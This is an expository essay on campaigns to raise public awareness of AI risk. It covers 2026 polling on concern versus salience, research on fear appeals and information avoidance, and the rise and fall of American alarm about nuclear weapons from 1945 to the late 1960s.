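# Keeping the risks of AI in public view: awareness campaigns and their limits

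## Awareness, concern and salience, and how polls measure them

Since about 2014, researchers and campaigners have warned the public about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI). Some warnings are about everyday harms, which people can already meet in their own lives, such as lost jobs, higher power bills or danger to children. Others are about transformative AI, meaning AI able to change society about as much as the industrial revolution did, and about existential risk from AI, the risk that it causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Most people say they are worried when a pollster raises the subject, but few bring it up themselves or vote on it. How wide that gap appears depends a good deal on the pollster's question.

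The American magazine The Argument measured both concern about AI and its salience in one poll of 3,008 registered voters, run from 29 May to 3 June 2026. Jain (2026), the magazine's director of political data, reported in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that 27% thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, but only 6% put AI among their two top issues. A quarter of the voters thought extinction likely and still left AI out of their top two.

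"Don't care" goes further than the data, because voters could rank only two issues, and someone who chose the cost of living and healthcare may still care about AI. It is more striking that expecting extinction seems to have little effect on whether voters rank AI. If 27% of the sample expect extinction and 25% expect it without ranking AI, then about 2% do both, which is roughly 7% of those who expect extinction. Among the remaining voters, who do not think extinction likely, between 5% and 6% ranked AI. The two shares are close, though rounding makes them rough.

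It helps to distinguish four terms when interpreting such a result. Awareness means having heard of a risk and being able to connect it with its cause. Concern means saying, when asked directly, that one is worried about the risk. Salience is how readily an issue comes to mind unprompted and how high it ranks against other issues. Action is what people do, such as how they vote, whom they write to, and what they join or pay for. The voters who expected extinction had heard of the risk and were presumably concerned about it, but its salience was low for nearly all of them.

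Awareness and concern need not rise together either. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,320 American adults in June and July 2026, found that 76% had heard, read or seen at least a moderate amount about AI, and 5% nothing. Among people who had not used AI in the past month, 53% had heard at least a moderate amount, and 54% expected AI's impact on the country over the next ten years to be negative. Among the heaviest users, the figures were 91% and 29%. People who like AI probably use it more, so these figures don't prove that learning about AI reduces concern, but they do mean that a person can know little about AI and still fear it.

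Hearing a lot about AI is also not full awareness, because someone who has heard a lot may still be unable to explain how AI might take a job or escape human control. Self-ratings have the same weakness, since they measure confidence as much as knowledge. When Quinnipiac University (2026) asked Americans in March 2026 how much they felt they knew about AI, 14% answered "a great deal" and 31% "a good amount", almost the same as a year earlier.

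### What each kind of question measures

In a direct question, a pollster names a danger and asks whether the respondent worries about it. This measures concern, but respondents can easily say they are worried because they don't have to weigh the danger against other problems. In March 2026 the polling firm Blue Rose Research asked 6,594 Americans a series of such questions. Its report, *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026), found that 79% were concerned that the government had no plan to protect workers from job losses driven by AI.

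Further down the same list, 56% were concerned that they or a family member would lose a job within a year because of AI, but only 52% were concerned about such a loss when no cause was given. Anyone who loses a job to AI has lost a job, so the second figure should be at least as high as the first. Mentioning AI seems to have added to the worry.

Small changes of wording can shift answers even more. When the firm asked about the long-term impact of AI on society, 18% said they were optimistic, compared with 44% when it asked about the future development of AI. In the first version, 29% answered "not sure", so the answer options may account for part of the difference. The answers still reflect real leanings. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked the same people twice about AI's impact on the country, about four months apart, their answers correlated at 0.64. But the percentages, including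 the 27% in The Argument's poll, are only rough measures of those leanings.

Tick-all questions let respondents choose as many items as they like. In spring 2026 YouGov (2026) gave 1,099 American adults a list of feelings about advances in AI, and 54% ticked "cautious", 47% "concerned" and 38% "skeptical". Because respondents don't have to choose between items, this format measures which descriptions of their views they accept but cannot establish their priorities.

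Older issues show most clearly how much the format inflates a figure. In April 2026 Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) let adults select every issue they thought important for the country, and ONS (2026) reported 80% for the National Health Service (NHS) and 74% for the economy. In the same month the pollster Ipsos asked 1,003 British adults to name the most important issue facing Britain and any other important issues. Ipsos' *Issues Index April 2026* (2026) reported 21% for the NHS and 33% for the economy. The 59-point gap on the NHS is far too large to be explained by differences between the samples.

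Pollsters mostly measure salience by using open questions or making respondents choose. The best-known open question is the most-important-problem question, which asks people to name the main problem facing the country. Gallup (2026) asks Americans this every month by telephone. In December 2025 AP-NORC (2025), a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, asked 1,146 adults to list up to five problems the government should work on. In July 2026 Pew Research Center (2026) asked people for the one issue they most wanted to hear their candidates for Congress discuss.

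Other firms have respondents choose from a list. In Navigator Research's *Congressional Battleground Issues Survey* (2026), likely voters in contested districts picked one top priority for Congress. In Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026), 1,012 voters chose the biggest issue facing the country out of sixteen, and then the second biggest. All of these polls, like The Argument's, came before alarm about AI surged in the autumn of 2026.

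| Poll | What respondents did | Share for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup, January to July 2026 | Named the most important problem | Under 0.5% in six months, 1% in April (computers and technology in general) |
| Pew Research Center, July 2026 | Named one issue for candidates to discuss | 2% (technology and AI together) |
| AP-NORC, December 2025 | Named up to five problems | 3% (technology, social media and AI together) |
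| Navigator Research, May 2026 | Picked one priority from a list | 1% |
| Echelon Insights, June 2026 | Picked one issue from a list | 1% |
| Echelon Insights, June 2026 | Picked a first and a second issue | 4% |
| Jain, May to June 2026 | Gave two top issues | 6% |

The two rows from Echelon Insights come from the same people in the same interview, and AI rose from 1% to 4% only because they could add a second choice. Puck's *July 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026) reports 2% and 4% when the question was asked again a month later. In June, 43% of the Echelon sample thought that AI would be more harmful than helpful for humanity, while 36% expected the reverse. A campaigner or a sceptic can therefore cite 1%, 4% or 43% from the same group of voters, depending on which figure suits their case.

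Open questions pose a particular difficulty because someone has to sort the answers. Gallup has no separate category for AI, so a respondent who fears losing her job to a machine may well be counted under "unemployment/jobs", and one who distrusts the technology companies under "corporate corruption". In AP-NORC's December poll, software classified the answers and a human coder validated the result, according to the published brief, *2026* (2025). AI shared a category with social media, so some of the 3% may have been thinking of phones in schools, while some people who were thinking of AI may have been counted in other categories.

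Pew's survey also tested how the question's format affects answers. It gave 1,793 respondents the open question and another 1,761 the same wording with five issues to choose from and a space for "other". A list reminds people of the issues on it. Healthcare rose from 4% on the open version to 19% on the list, and the economy from 27% to 47%, while the share giving no answer or unable to name an issue fell from 27% to 2%. AI was not on the list, so that version hid any mentions of it within the 3% labelled "something else".

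The way a poll is reported can also hide an issue. Pew's report *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026) includes in its main table only answers that at least 4% of registered voters gave, so AI does not appear there.

In a ranking of 39 issues, Blue Rose Research placed AI 29th but found that it had risen in importance more than any other issue over the past year. The firm's slides don't explain how it built the ranking, and commentators drew opposite conclusions from it. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* stressed that AI had passed guns, climate change and abortion. The political scientist Andy Hall, in a post reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Do Americans really hate AI?*, concluded that outside the technology world Americans "really don't care about AI yet".

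Both are fair descriptions of 29th place. A rank shows the order of issues but not the distance between them, and near the bottom of such lists the distances are tiny. In Echelon's June poll, seven of the sixteen issues, including AI, gun rights and the environment, were each the first choice of 1% of the sample, or about ten people. Hall's larger point still holds. He argues that Americans have disliked social media for a decade and no meaningful political action has followed, so negative answers about AI are weak evidence that action is coming.

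### The same gap outside the United States

British polls show a similar pattern. In King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026), seven in ten people were worried about AI's economic impacts. Yet AI was not among the twelve issues Ipsos listed for April, the lowest at 8%, or the eleven in its *Issues Index July 2026* (2026).

Two international surveys from mid-2026 differ more sharply. The research firm Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, and GZERO Media (2026) reported that just over a third put AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration and energy security. For *What Worries the World?* (2026), Ipsos asked 22,032 adults in 30 countries to choose the three most worrying topics in their own country. Crime and inflation led with 32% each, a smaller share than Public First found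 for AI, and AI was not in the top five.

The time horizon probably explains part of the difference. Ipsos asked about current worries, while Public First asked about the years ahead, and many people may see AI as a problem that has not arrived yet. But the polls also covered different countries and offered different lists of options, so comparing them cannot confirm this explanation. A single poll could test it by asking a random half of its sample about worries now and the other half about the years ahead.

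### Three explanations for low salience

Someone who leaves AI off a list of important problems may not know about the risk, may know about it but rank other problems higher, or may prefer not to know. Polls record all three cases the same way, though each would call for a different kind of campaign.

Plain ignorance of AI is now rare. In Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026), 67.8% of American adults had seen news about AI at least weekly in the past month. Ignorance of particular risks could be much more common. To find out, pollsters would have to ask people to explain in their own words how AI might do serious harm. An experiment could then test whether ignorance keeps salience low. Researchers would inform a random half of a sample about the risk, wait some weeks, and ask everyone the most-important-problem question. If ignorance were the obstacle, the informed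 half should name AI more often. The Argument's poll gives some reason to doubt that they would, since voters who already thought extinction likely hardly ranked AI higher than other voters did.

The idea that other problems compete with AI for voters' attention fits the polls better. In Echelon's June survey, 46% chose the cost of living as their first or second issue. Jain argues that the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see AI's impact in their own lives. Hall expects a real backlash once unemployment rises by about two percentage points and people blame AI for it.

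The share of people who name an issue as a priority can change sharply with circumstances. AP-NORC found that 2% of Americans named abortion in 2020, before the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*, compared with 16% in December 2024 and 4% a year later. If AI ranks low because it competes with other issues, it should rise when prices stop rising, even among people whose opinion of AI has not changed. Testing this would require interviewing the same people repeatedly. Asking them to divide a fixed number of points among problems would also help, because it would show whether AI is a voter's close third or receives few or no points.

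Even a voter who ranks AI as the top issue may have no obvious way to act on it. In the Pew survey that Daniller and colleagues describe, 51% of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy, the highest share among twelve policy areas, compared with 25% on the economy.

The remaining possibility is information avoidance, in which people choose not to learn something free and useful because knowing it would hurt. Ordinary polls can hardly detect it. A person who sees a headline about AI and scrolls past it counts as exposed in Verasight's figure, and her silence on an open question looks like indifference. To detect avoidance, researchers could offer some respondents a free forecast of what AI will do to their occupation, offer others an equally long report on something harmless, and count the refusals. A higher refusal rate for the forecast, especially among those who expect bad news, would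 suggest avoidance. People who merely rank AI low should refuse both reports about equally often.

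## Why people turn away from frightening information

Some people who warn about AI believe that others ignore the danger partly because it is unsettling. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a catalogue of arguments about AI risk, records six speakers who argue that complacency and denial delay work on AI safety. They say that people don't feel the danger because no catastrophe has happened yet, and that researchers and institutions censor themselves or deny the risks because they find them disturbing. If the public reacts the same way, a more alarming campaign could lose its audience.

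Since the early 1950s, psychologists have studied whether frightening messages make people turn away, mostly using messages about health. Their experiments usually test people who have already seen or heard such a message. Economists have looked more closely at people who choose not to receive one.

### Early experiments on teeth and tetanus

A fear appeal is a message that tries to change behaviour by describing a threat. The first well-known experiment on fear appeals, reported in *Effects of Fear-Arousing Communications* (Janis and Feshbach, 1953), used the threat of tooth decay. Janis and Feshbach divided 200 Connecticut high-school students into a control group and three groups that each heard a different version of a 15-minute illustrated lecture on dental hygiene. All three versions contained the same facts and advice, but the strong version stressed pain, disease and damage to the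 body, the moderate one described these dangers more factually, and the minimal one rarely mentioned them. The students answered questionnaires a week before the lecture, straight after it and a week later.

All three groups learned the facts equally well. Students who heard the strong lecture rated theirs the most interesting, but they also disliked it most. A week later, it had changed their habits least. In the minimal group, the share of students who had moved towards the recommended habits exceeded the share who had moved away by 36 percentage points, compared with 22 points in the moderate group and 8 in the strong group. The 8-point difference was not statistically significant. The minimal group was also the most resistant to a later message that contradicted the lecture.

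Janis and Feshbach suggested that a strong appeal leaves people tense if its advice doesn't reassure them enough, which gives them a motive to ignore the threat or play it down. Their results fit this explanation but don't prove it, because they inferred the tension's effect from the pattern of answers. Their evidence on behaviour also came from teenagers' reports of their own tooth-brushing.

Later experiments gave conflicting results. *Psychic Defenses Against High Fear Appeals*, an early article on the dispute, mentions several successful replications, but also a study by Insko and colleagues in which high fear persuaded people better than low fear. In the 1980s, Boster and Mongeau's *Fear-Arousing Persuasive Messages* still described the evidence as paradoxical, because frightening messages made people more likely to follow the advice in some experiments and less likely in others.

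Howard Leventhal's tetanus research at Yale University suggested that the advice might matter more than the amount of fear. In *Effects of Fear and Specificity of Recommendation upon Attitudes and Behavior*, Leventhal, Singer and Jones (1965) gave students more or less frightening material about the disease and urged them to get an injection. Some received only this general advice. Others also received a specific plan, with a campus map that marked the health centre and a request to find a free moment in their weekly timetable.

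Fear made the students more favourable to the injection and more likely to say they would get it, but the level of fear did not affect who got it. About 28% of those with a plan got the injection, compared with 3% of those without one. The groups were small, so 28% amounts to about eight students. Some fear still seemed necessary for anyone to act. *Psychic Defenses Against High Fear Appeals* describes a Leventhal study in which high fear led more Yale seniors to get the injection, so either the results varied between his experiments or this account mistook students' intentions for injections they received.

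### The Extended Parallel Process Model

In 1992 the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed the Extended Parallel Process Model (EPPM) to explain when frightening messages work and when they fail. It builds on Leventhal's idea that a frightened person can try to control either the danger or the fear.

According to the model, someone who receives a frightening message first considers how bad the harm would be (its severity) and how likely it is to happen to her (her susceptibility). If the threat seems trivial or remote, she loses interest. If it seems both serious and likely, she becomes afraid, and the fear leads her to consider whether a remedy works (response efficacy) and whether she can carry it out (self-efficacy).

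People frightened by a warning try to avert the danger if they believe they can, usually by following the advice. Witte calls this danger control. If they believe they can't, they try to get rid of the fear by avoiding the subject, denying the threat or dismissing the message as manipulation. Witte calls this fear control. A more frightening message should therefore help when people trust the remedy and do harm when they don't.

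Suppose a bookkeeper sees an advertisement warning that AI will replace most bookkeepers within three years. She is frightened because losing her income would be serious and her employer has just bought the software. If the advertisement suggests nothing she can do, the extended parallel process model (EPPM) predicts that she will calm herself, perhaps by recalling that people said the same about spreadsheets, and skip the next such advertisement.

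Suppose the advertisement adds that her state legislature will vote next week on a bill to pay for retraining, and gives a number for calling her legislator. She can easily call, so her self-efficacy is high. Response efficacy is harder to establish because the bill has to pass, the retraining has to lead to a job, and one call is unlikely to decide the vote. She must also believe that other people will call, which is difficult if she thinks few share her worry.

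Most remedies for the risks of AI require governments or companies to act, unlike brushing one's teeth or getting a tetanus injection, which work whatever other people do. A campaign therefore has to tell people what to do and also persuade them that joint action can succeed. This is one reason some campaigners doubt that warnings about extinction can move the public.

The model is hard to apply to polls because people who see no threat and people who are suppressing their fear may both ignore an advertisement. A researcher could tell them apart by adding a believable remedy to the advertisement, which should regain the attention of the frightened people but make little difference to those who never felt threatened.

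### What the combined experiments found

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) tested many of these ideas together by combining 127 articles, which contained 248 separate samples and 27,372 participants. Each experiment compared people who received a frightening message with people who received a milder message, a neutral one or none. The analysis merged measures of attitudes, intentions and behaviour into one score for each sample.

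The average effect was 0.29 standard deviations in the direction the message recommended. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who received the fear appeal scored higher than about 61% of the comparison group. In the table, a positive figure means the more frightening message worked better than the alternative.

| Messages compared | Average effect, in standard deviations | 95% confidence interval | Samples |
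|---|---|---|---|
| All fear appeals | 0.29 | 0.22 to 0.35 | 248 |
| Fear appeals with an efficacy statement | 0.43 | 0.31 to 0.55 | 92 |
| Fear appeals without an efficacy statement | 0.21 | 0.13 to 0.29 | 154 |
| Fear appeals that recommend a one-time action | 0.43 | 0.30 to 0.56 | 82 |
| Fear appeals that recommend a repeated action | 0.21 | 0.14 to 0.29 | 166 |
| Fear appeals about the environment or society | 0.24 | 0.02 to 0.45 | 13 |
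| High fear against moderate fear | −0.05 | −0.34 to 0.24 | 21 |

Fear appeals had about twice the effect when they included an efficacy statement, which tells people that the remedy works or that they can carry it out. The extended parallel process model (EPPM) predicts this difference. But appeals without such a statement still worked on average, which contradicts the stronger claim that fear backfires unless a remedy comes with it. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no type of message, behaviour or audience for which fear appeals reliably backfired.

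They also tested the idea, which Janis developed after the dental experiment, that persuasion rises with fear up to a point and then falls. High fear did about as well as moderate fear, but the confidence interval is wide and one of the 21 values is extreme. That value, −2.58, comes from a 1965 vaccination experiment by Leventhal and colleagues, apparently the one on tetanus, whose abstract reports that the level of fear did not affect action. Excluding it changes the result little, since the simple average of the values is −0.06 with it and 0.06 without it.

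The analysis therefore gives good reason to reject the general claim that frightening people backfires. It is less reassuring for a campaign about AI, because everyone in the treatment groups received the message, while people who see it on their phones can scroll past it. If the most frightened people are the most likely to do so, experiments of this kind will overstate how well the message works in public.

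Leaving out an efficacy statement is also a weak test of how people react when they see no way to avoid a danger. Smokers know they can quit, whether or not an advertisement mentions it, but many people have no idea what would make AI safer. In an anti-smoking experiment by Wong and Cappella that the analysis includes, the effect on intentions was −0.01 with weak efficacy information and 0.81 with strong. This appears to support Witte clearly, but other studies don't fit as well. In an experiment on exercise by Wurtele and Maddux, the fear appeal had an effect of 1.42 with no efficacy message and −0.11 with a message about self-efficacy, although each figure is based on only 40 people. Witte's own 1995 study with Morrison found an effect of −0.32, even though its message included an efficacy statement.

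Because the results vary so much, the average is a poor guide to any single campaign. The messages with and without efficacy statements also came from separate studies, which may have differed in other ways. An earlier meta-analysis by Peters, Ruiter and Kok in 2013 found negative effects for some outcomes.

In about four-fifths of the samples, researchers measured the outcome on the same day as the message. The average participant was under 23, and most of the messages concerned health. An experiment in which students read about a disease and state their intentions an hour later cannot show whether a population will stay alert to a danger for ten years. The messages worked better for one-time actions, which suggests that campaigners could more easily get someone to make a single phone call than keep her involved.

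### Choosing not to know

*Information Avoidance*, a 2017 review by Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein, brought together research on people who decline useful information. It defined avoidance as active only when a person knows the information is available and either has free access to it or would avoid it even if it were free. This excludes people who have never heard of a risk and people who would read about it if they had the time.

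Sicherman, Loewenstein and colleagues (2016) used daily records of online logins to American retirement accounts and found that logins fell by 9.5% after the market declined. Economists call this the ostrich effect. Not looking lets investors postpone the unpleasantness of seeing a loss. But ignoring a bad week may also be sensible for someone who will not retire for decades, so not everyone who stops checking does so out of dread.

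Huntington's disease is a fatal inherited brain disease, and a child of an affected parent has a 50% chance of inheriting it. A genetic test can show whether the child has inherited it, and health insurance generally pays for the test. Yet *Measuring Information Preferences* (Ho, Hagmann and Loewenstein, 2019) cites a finding by Oster and colleagues that only 7% of people at high risk choose to find out.

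Testing for Huntington's disease cannot lead to a cure, but the result would still help someone decide whether to have children, how much to save and when to retire. Oster and colleagues found that untested people tended to make these decisions as if they did not have the disease. People were more likely to get tested as their risk rose, so at least some stop avoiding the truth when the signs grow stronger.

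People can be more likely to avoid bad news when it is more severe. Ganguly and Tasoff let laboratory participants give up part of their earnings to avoid learning the result of a herpes test. About three times as many paid to avoid the result for the more feared of the two types of the virus as for the other. This is consistent with people avoiding distress, since those who merely had no use for the information would have no reason to pay.

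To compare how much people tend to avoid information, Ho and colleagues wrote imaginary situations in which someone could learn something useful but possibly painful. According to Scientific American, they gave 380 participants situations involving health, finances and other people's opinions. The Psychologist reports that participants said they would definitely or probably not want to know 32% of the time on average. For example, 24% would rather not learn that a friend had hated a book they had given as a present. Imaginary choices are weaker evidence than refusing a real test, but they suggest that people avoid information about much more than grave illness.

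Most of this research concerns facts about one's own life, such as a gene or a bank balance. A dangerous technology affects everyone, so other people's ignorance may matter too. *Heads in the Sand* (Sonderegger, Tufano and Woo, 2025) models people who suffer in advance when they expect a bad future. If others ignore a shared danger, it becomes more likely to do harm, which makes the facts more painful to face. The model therefore predicts that ignorance of such a danger can be contagious. This might apply to the risks of AI, but a general article about AI tells a reader much less about her own future than a genetic test does, so she may also have less to dread in reading it.

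### Avoiding the news

Surveys of news audiences come closer to the situation an AI campaign faces. In the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report* for 2025, which covered 48 markets, 40% of people said they sometimes or often avoided the news, up from 29% in 2017. The most common reason they gave was its bad effect on their mood.

Americans report a similar weariness. Pew Research Center surveyed more than 3,500 adults in December 2025, and about half said the amount of news wore them out. Six in ten had cut back on news, and two-thirds had stopped using a particular source. More said that most of the news they came across was irrelevant to their lives than said it was relevant.

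This last finding suggests that people do not always avoid news out of fear. A 2026 American Press Institute survey of Americans aged 13 and over also suggests this. About half said they actively tried to avoid news in general, and about three in five avoided news about President Trump or national politics. Seven in ten avoided celebrity news, and probably few of them did so out of fear.

Distress plays some part in why people avoid news. About a third of those surveyed said that news overwhelmed them or was too stressful. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to avoid news about Trump (68% to 50%), which suggests that people avoid a subject more when it upsets or angers them. But a survey that counts avoiders without asking for their reasons can't show how many are frightened rather than angry or bored.

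### Terror management theory

According to terror management theory, reminders of death change how people think about matters unrelated to dying. Jeff Greenberg, Tom Pyszczynski and Sheldon Solomon developed the theory in the 1980s from the work of the anthropologist Ernest Becker. They argued that people cope with knowing they will die by holding on to their self-esteem and to a cultural worldview that gives life meaning.

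Terror management theory distinguishes two defences against thoughts of death. Soon after a reminder, people try to push the thought away, for instance by disputing the evidence that they are in danger. Once they are no longer consciously thinking about death, they defend their self-esteem and their worldview. If this is right, a warning that AI might kill people could first provoke denial and later strengthen loyalties that have nothing to do with AI.

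In a classic experiment published in 1994, American students wrote about either their own death or watching television, a neutral subject. They then read an essay praising the United States and one criticising it. Those who had written about death showed a stronger preference for the writer who praised the country.

Many Labs 4, a replication project (Klein et al., 2022), repeated this experiment in 17 laboratories, with 1,550 participants after exclusions. To test whether expert advice makes a replication more likely to succeed, some laboratories followed a procedure on which the original researchers had advised, while others worked out their own. The effect did not appear under either procedure, so the project could not show whether the advice helped.

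Supporters of the theory objected that an early version of the analysis had included laboratories with too few participants. They could also cite a 2010 review of 277 experiments that found a moderate average effect. But a review of published work will overstate an effect if journals prefer positive results, and a large replication with a plan fixed in advance is much less prone to that problem. Many Labs 4 tested only one experiment, so it doesn't refute the whole theory, but it considerably weakens the case for using the theory to predict how people will respond to a warning.

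Evidence for the theory's predictions about fear appeals is also weak. Of the 248 samples that Tannenbaum and colleagues analysed, 89 involved messages that mentioned death. The theory implies that mentioning death should weaken messages asking people to give up something that boosts their self-esteem, such as a suntan. For these messages, the average effect was −0.11 when they mentioned death and 0.48 when they didn't. The difference is in the predicted direction, but only six of these samples involved messages that didn't mention death, and the two confidence intervals overlap. The analysis also found no reliable evidence that messages about death work better after a delay.

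### Fear, fatigue and indifference about AI

There is little direct evidence that fear makes people avoid news or thoughts about AI, and surveys or experiments that measure this are hard to find. The closest research applies theories of threat and efficacy to other behaviour. *AI anxiety and AI learning intention among Chinese university students* (2026) examines whether students who feel threatened by AI are more motivated to improve their AI skills. It cites earlier work in which anxiety was associated with less engagement, and other work in which anxious people who were more confident in their abilities were also more motivated to learn. The second pattern fits Witte's model, but the 2026 study surveyed students only once, so it cannot show that anxiety causes either response.

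*How AI threat perception relates to post-adoptive AI agent engagement* (2026) proposes that workers who fear being replaced by AI may build up their skills and confidence, or may become defensive. The paper concerns whether people use AI, though, and a worker who studies AI every evening to protect her job could still avoid every article about whether anyone can control it.

In a Talker Research (2026) survey of 2,000 American adults, 54% said they were getting tired of hearing about AI, and 46% thought it was everywhere and nearly impossible to escape. In addition, 40% viewed AI positively and 30% negatively. Many of the people who are tired of hearing about AI probably like the technology, and people can tire of product announcements as easily as of warnings.

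Worry does not seem to keep people from using AI. In Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026), half of Americans described themselves as worried about AI, as did 48% of daily users. The share of Americans who said they were angry about it rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026. Angry people may be quicker than frightened ones to confront a problem, so it would be a mistake to treat all negative feelings about AI as fear that leads to withdrawal.

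Ordinary indifference could explain many of the same answers. The Phoenix Center's *Substance or Spectacle?*, an analysis of an earlier Pew survey, found that nearly three in four workers were concerned about AI's effect on workers in general, but only one in three about its effect on themselves. In EPPM terms, many accept that the threat is severe but don't think they are susceptible. They would lose interest at the first appraisal, before becoming frightened enough to suppress anything. Some may be in denial, but others may have judged correctly that AI is unlikely to affect their jobs soon.

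The Argument's poll also gives some reason to doubt that the public is in denial, since voters who denied the danger to protect themselves would presumably have called extinction unlikely. Those who called it likely but ranked other issues higher may still avoid thinking about it, or may believe they can do nothing about it, but the poll did not measure either.

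## Nuclear weapons, 1945 to 1991: two periods of public alarm

Most experiments on fear appeals measure a reaction within hours, but the record on nuclear weapons covers more than four decades. Throughout that time, scientists, activists and film-makers warned Americans about the weapons, and pollsters repeatedly asked people how they felt. Americans became alarmed twice, in the years before the test ban treaty of 1963 and again in the early 1980s. Both times the alarm faded, although the weapons remained.

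### The atomic scientists' campaign, 1945 to 1947

After the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, many scientists who had worked on the bomb began to campaign for international control of atomic energy. They argued that other countries would soon build their own bombs and that no defence could stop an attack. That autumn, groups from the wartime laboratories formed what became the Federation of American Scientists, which lobbied Congress and briefed journalists.

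In March 1946 the federation helped publish *One World or None*, a collection of short essays by Albert Einstein, Niels Bohr, J. Robert Oppenheimer and others. In it, the physicist Philip Morrison, who had inspected the ruins of Hiroshima, described what a single bomb would do to New York. The book sold about 100,000 copies.

The campaigners used fear openly. Harold Urey, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist, began a magazine article in January 1946 by telling readers that he was writing to frighten them. In June 1947 the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine founded by scientists in Chicago, put the Doomsday Clock on its cover with the hands at seven minutes to midnight. The artist, Martyl Langsdorf, chose that time largely because it looked right on the page. After the first Soviet atomic test in 1949, the editor moved the hands to three minutes to midnight. Each later change gave newspapers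 a reason to write about the danger again.

The scientists offered a remedy, but only governments could carry it out. A reader frightened by *One World or None* could do little more than write to a senator.

### What Americans thought of the bomb in 1946

Two months after Hiroshima, Gallup asked Americans to name the most important problem facing the country over the next year. Jobs came first with 42% and strikes second with 32%. Only 2% named control of the atomic bomb, the same share that named food shortages. Another 7% named world peace, and some of them may have been thinking of the bomb.

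A more thorough study followed in 1946. The US Navy planned to explode atomic bombs among a fleet of target ships at Bikini Atoll in July, so a committee of the Social Science Research Council arranged surveys for June and August. Cottrell and Eberhart (1948) presented the research in a book, *American Opinion on World Affairs in the Atomic Age*. Eberhart (1947) had already described the longer interviews in the *Bulletin*.

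By August, 98% of American adults had heard of the bomb, including people who had never heard of the United Nations. Almost all of them stressed its destructive power. Yet half told interviewers they were not worried about it at all, many others said they worried very little, and only a quarter said they were worried.

About one in seven of the unworried people said that the bomb posed no threat to the United States, for instance because no other country had it. A smaller group felt personally safe because they were old or lived far from any target. Most of the rest accepted that the bomb was dangerous but said that worrying would not help, that they were too busy, or that the matter belonged to the government and the scientists. One man said he knew the bomb could wipe out cities, "but I let the government worry about it".

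These answers suggest that more facts about the bomb would not have alarmed many more people. Eberhart noted that many respondents expected other countries to build it fairly soon, but that they still argued the United States should keep its "secret" as though no one else could discover it. They had heard the scientists' point and could repeat it, but they did not draw the same conclusion.

Some people found comfort in the bomb's power, reasoning that no government would dare start a war with such a weapon, or that they themselves would die too quickly to notice. These arguments became easier to make as scientists made the bomb sound more terrible.

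The survey had no baseline from before the campaign, so it cannot show how much worry the scientists had caused. Without them, perhaps fewer than a quarter of adults would have been worried. People may also have hidden their fear from interviewers. But the interviews showed that people paid little attention to the scientists' proposed remedy, which was to put the bomb under United Nations control. A third of adults could not say, even in general terms, what the United Nations was for. Among those who could, a large majority opposed giving it control, mostly because they thought this meant handing the secret to foreigners.

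### Fallout and the test ban of 1963

Alarm spread more widely in the 1950s, when the weapons began to affect people far from any war. In *From Activism to Apathy*, Boyer (1984) traces the change to the hydrogen bomb. An American test series in 1954 scattered radioactive ash over 7,000 square miles of the Pacific and sickened Japanese fishermen 85 miles away, one of whom died. Radioactive rain fell on Chicago in 1955, and in 1959 strontium-90, a radioactive product of the explosions, began to appear in American wheat and milk.

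Strontium-90 frightened parents because the body treats it much like calcium. It falls on pasture, passes through cows into milk, and settles in the bones and teeth of growing children. In late 1958 a citizens' committee in St Louis and scientists at Washington University began asking parents to send in their children's milk teeth. The first results, published in 1961, showed that children born in the mid-1950s had more strontium-90 in their teeth than children born at the start of the decade. Sending in a tooth also let families take part in the study, while few warnings about Hiroshima had given people a way to participate.

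The National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE) turned this fear into a demand that governments stop testing. Activists founded it in 1957 and bought large newspaper advertisements. One showed Benjamin Spock, the country's best-known baby doctor, frowning at a small girl above the caption "Dr. Spock Is Worried." By late 1959, 77% of Americans wanted to extend the temporary halt to testing then in force.

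A test ban was a simpler demand than international control of atomic energy, and people could see how it would benefit their children. This probably helped the campaign, but Americans had other reasons to be afraid at the time. Children were practising for air raids at school, and the Soviet Union now had missiles that could reach the United States. In 1961 President Kennedy urged the country to build shelters, and his administration distributed 35 million copies of a civil defence booklet. The Cuban missile crisis came in October 1962. We cannot tell from surveys how much of the public's alarm came from strontium-90 in milk and how much from Kennedy telling people to prepare for war.

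Fear of the Soviet Union could also weaken the campaign, because people who felt more threatened by war did not necessarily want fewer weapons. Boyer reports that opposition to testing fell when relations with Moscow worsened and rose when they improved.

In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water, though they could still test underground. The US Senate approved the treaty by a large majority on 24 September, and much of the press welcomed it as a first step towards ending the nuclear threat.

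### The quiet after 1963

Attention then fell quickly. The Student Peace Union, which had drawn hundreds of delegates to its earlier conventions, attracted 25 in the spring of 1964 and disbanded. Magazines published far fewer articles about nuclear weapons, and fewer novels and films about nuclear war came out.

Polls also suggest a steep fall. The last three rows of the table come from Boyer, and the first comes from the Gallup poll of October 1945.

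| Year | What people named | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | Controlling the atomic bomb, as the most important problem of the next year | 2% |
| 1959 | War, especially nuclear war, as the most urgent problem | 64% |
| 1965 | The same | 16% |
| 1969 | The danger of nuclear war, among the two or three most important problems | 2% |

The drop from 64% to 16% may overstate the decline in concern. Boyer's note cites both a book about Americans' hopes and fears and a volume of Gallup polls, and people are more likely to mention war when asked what they fear for their country than when asked about its problems. The figure for 1969 counts nuclear war separately from Vietnam, which 63% named. The disappearance of the organisations is firmer evidence that interest had collapsed.

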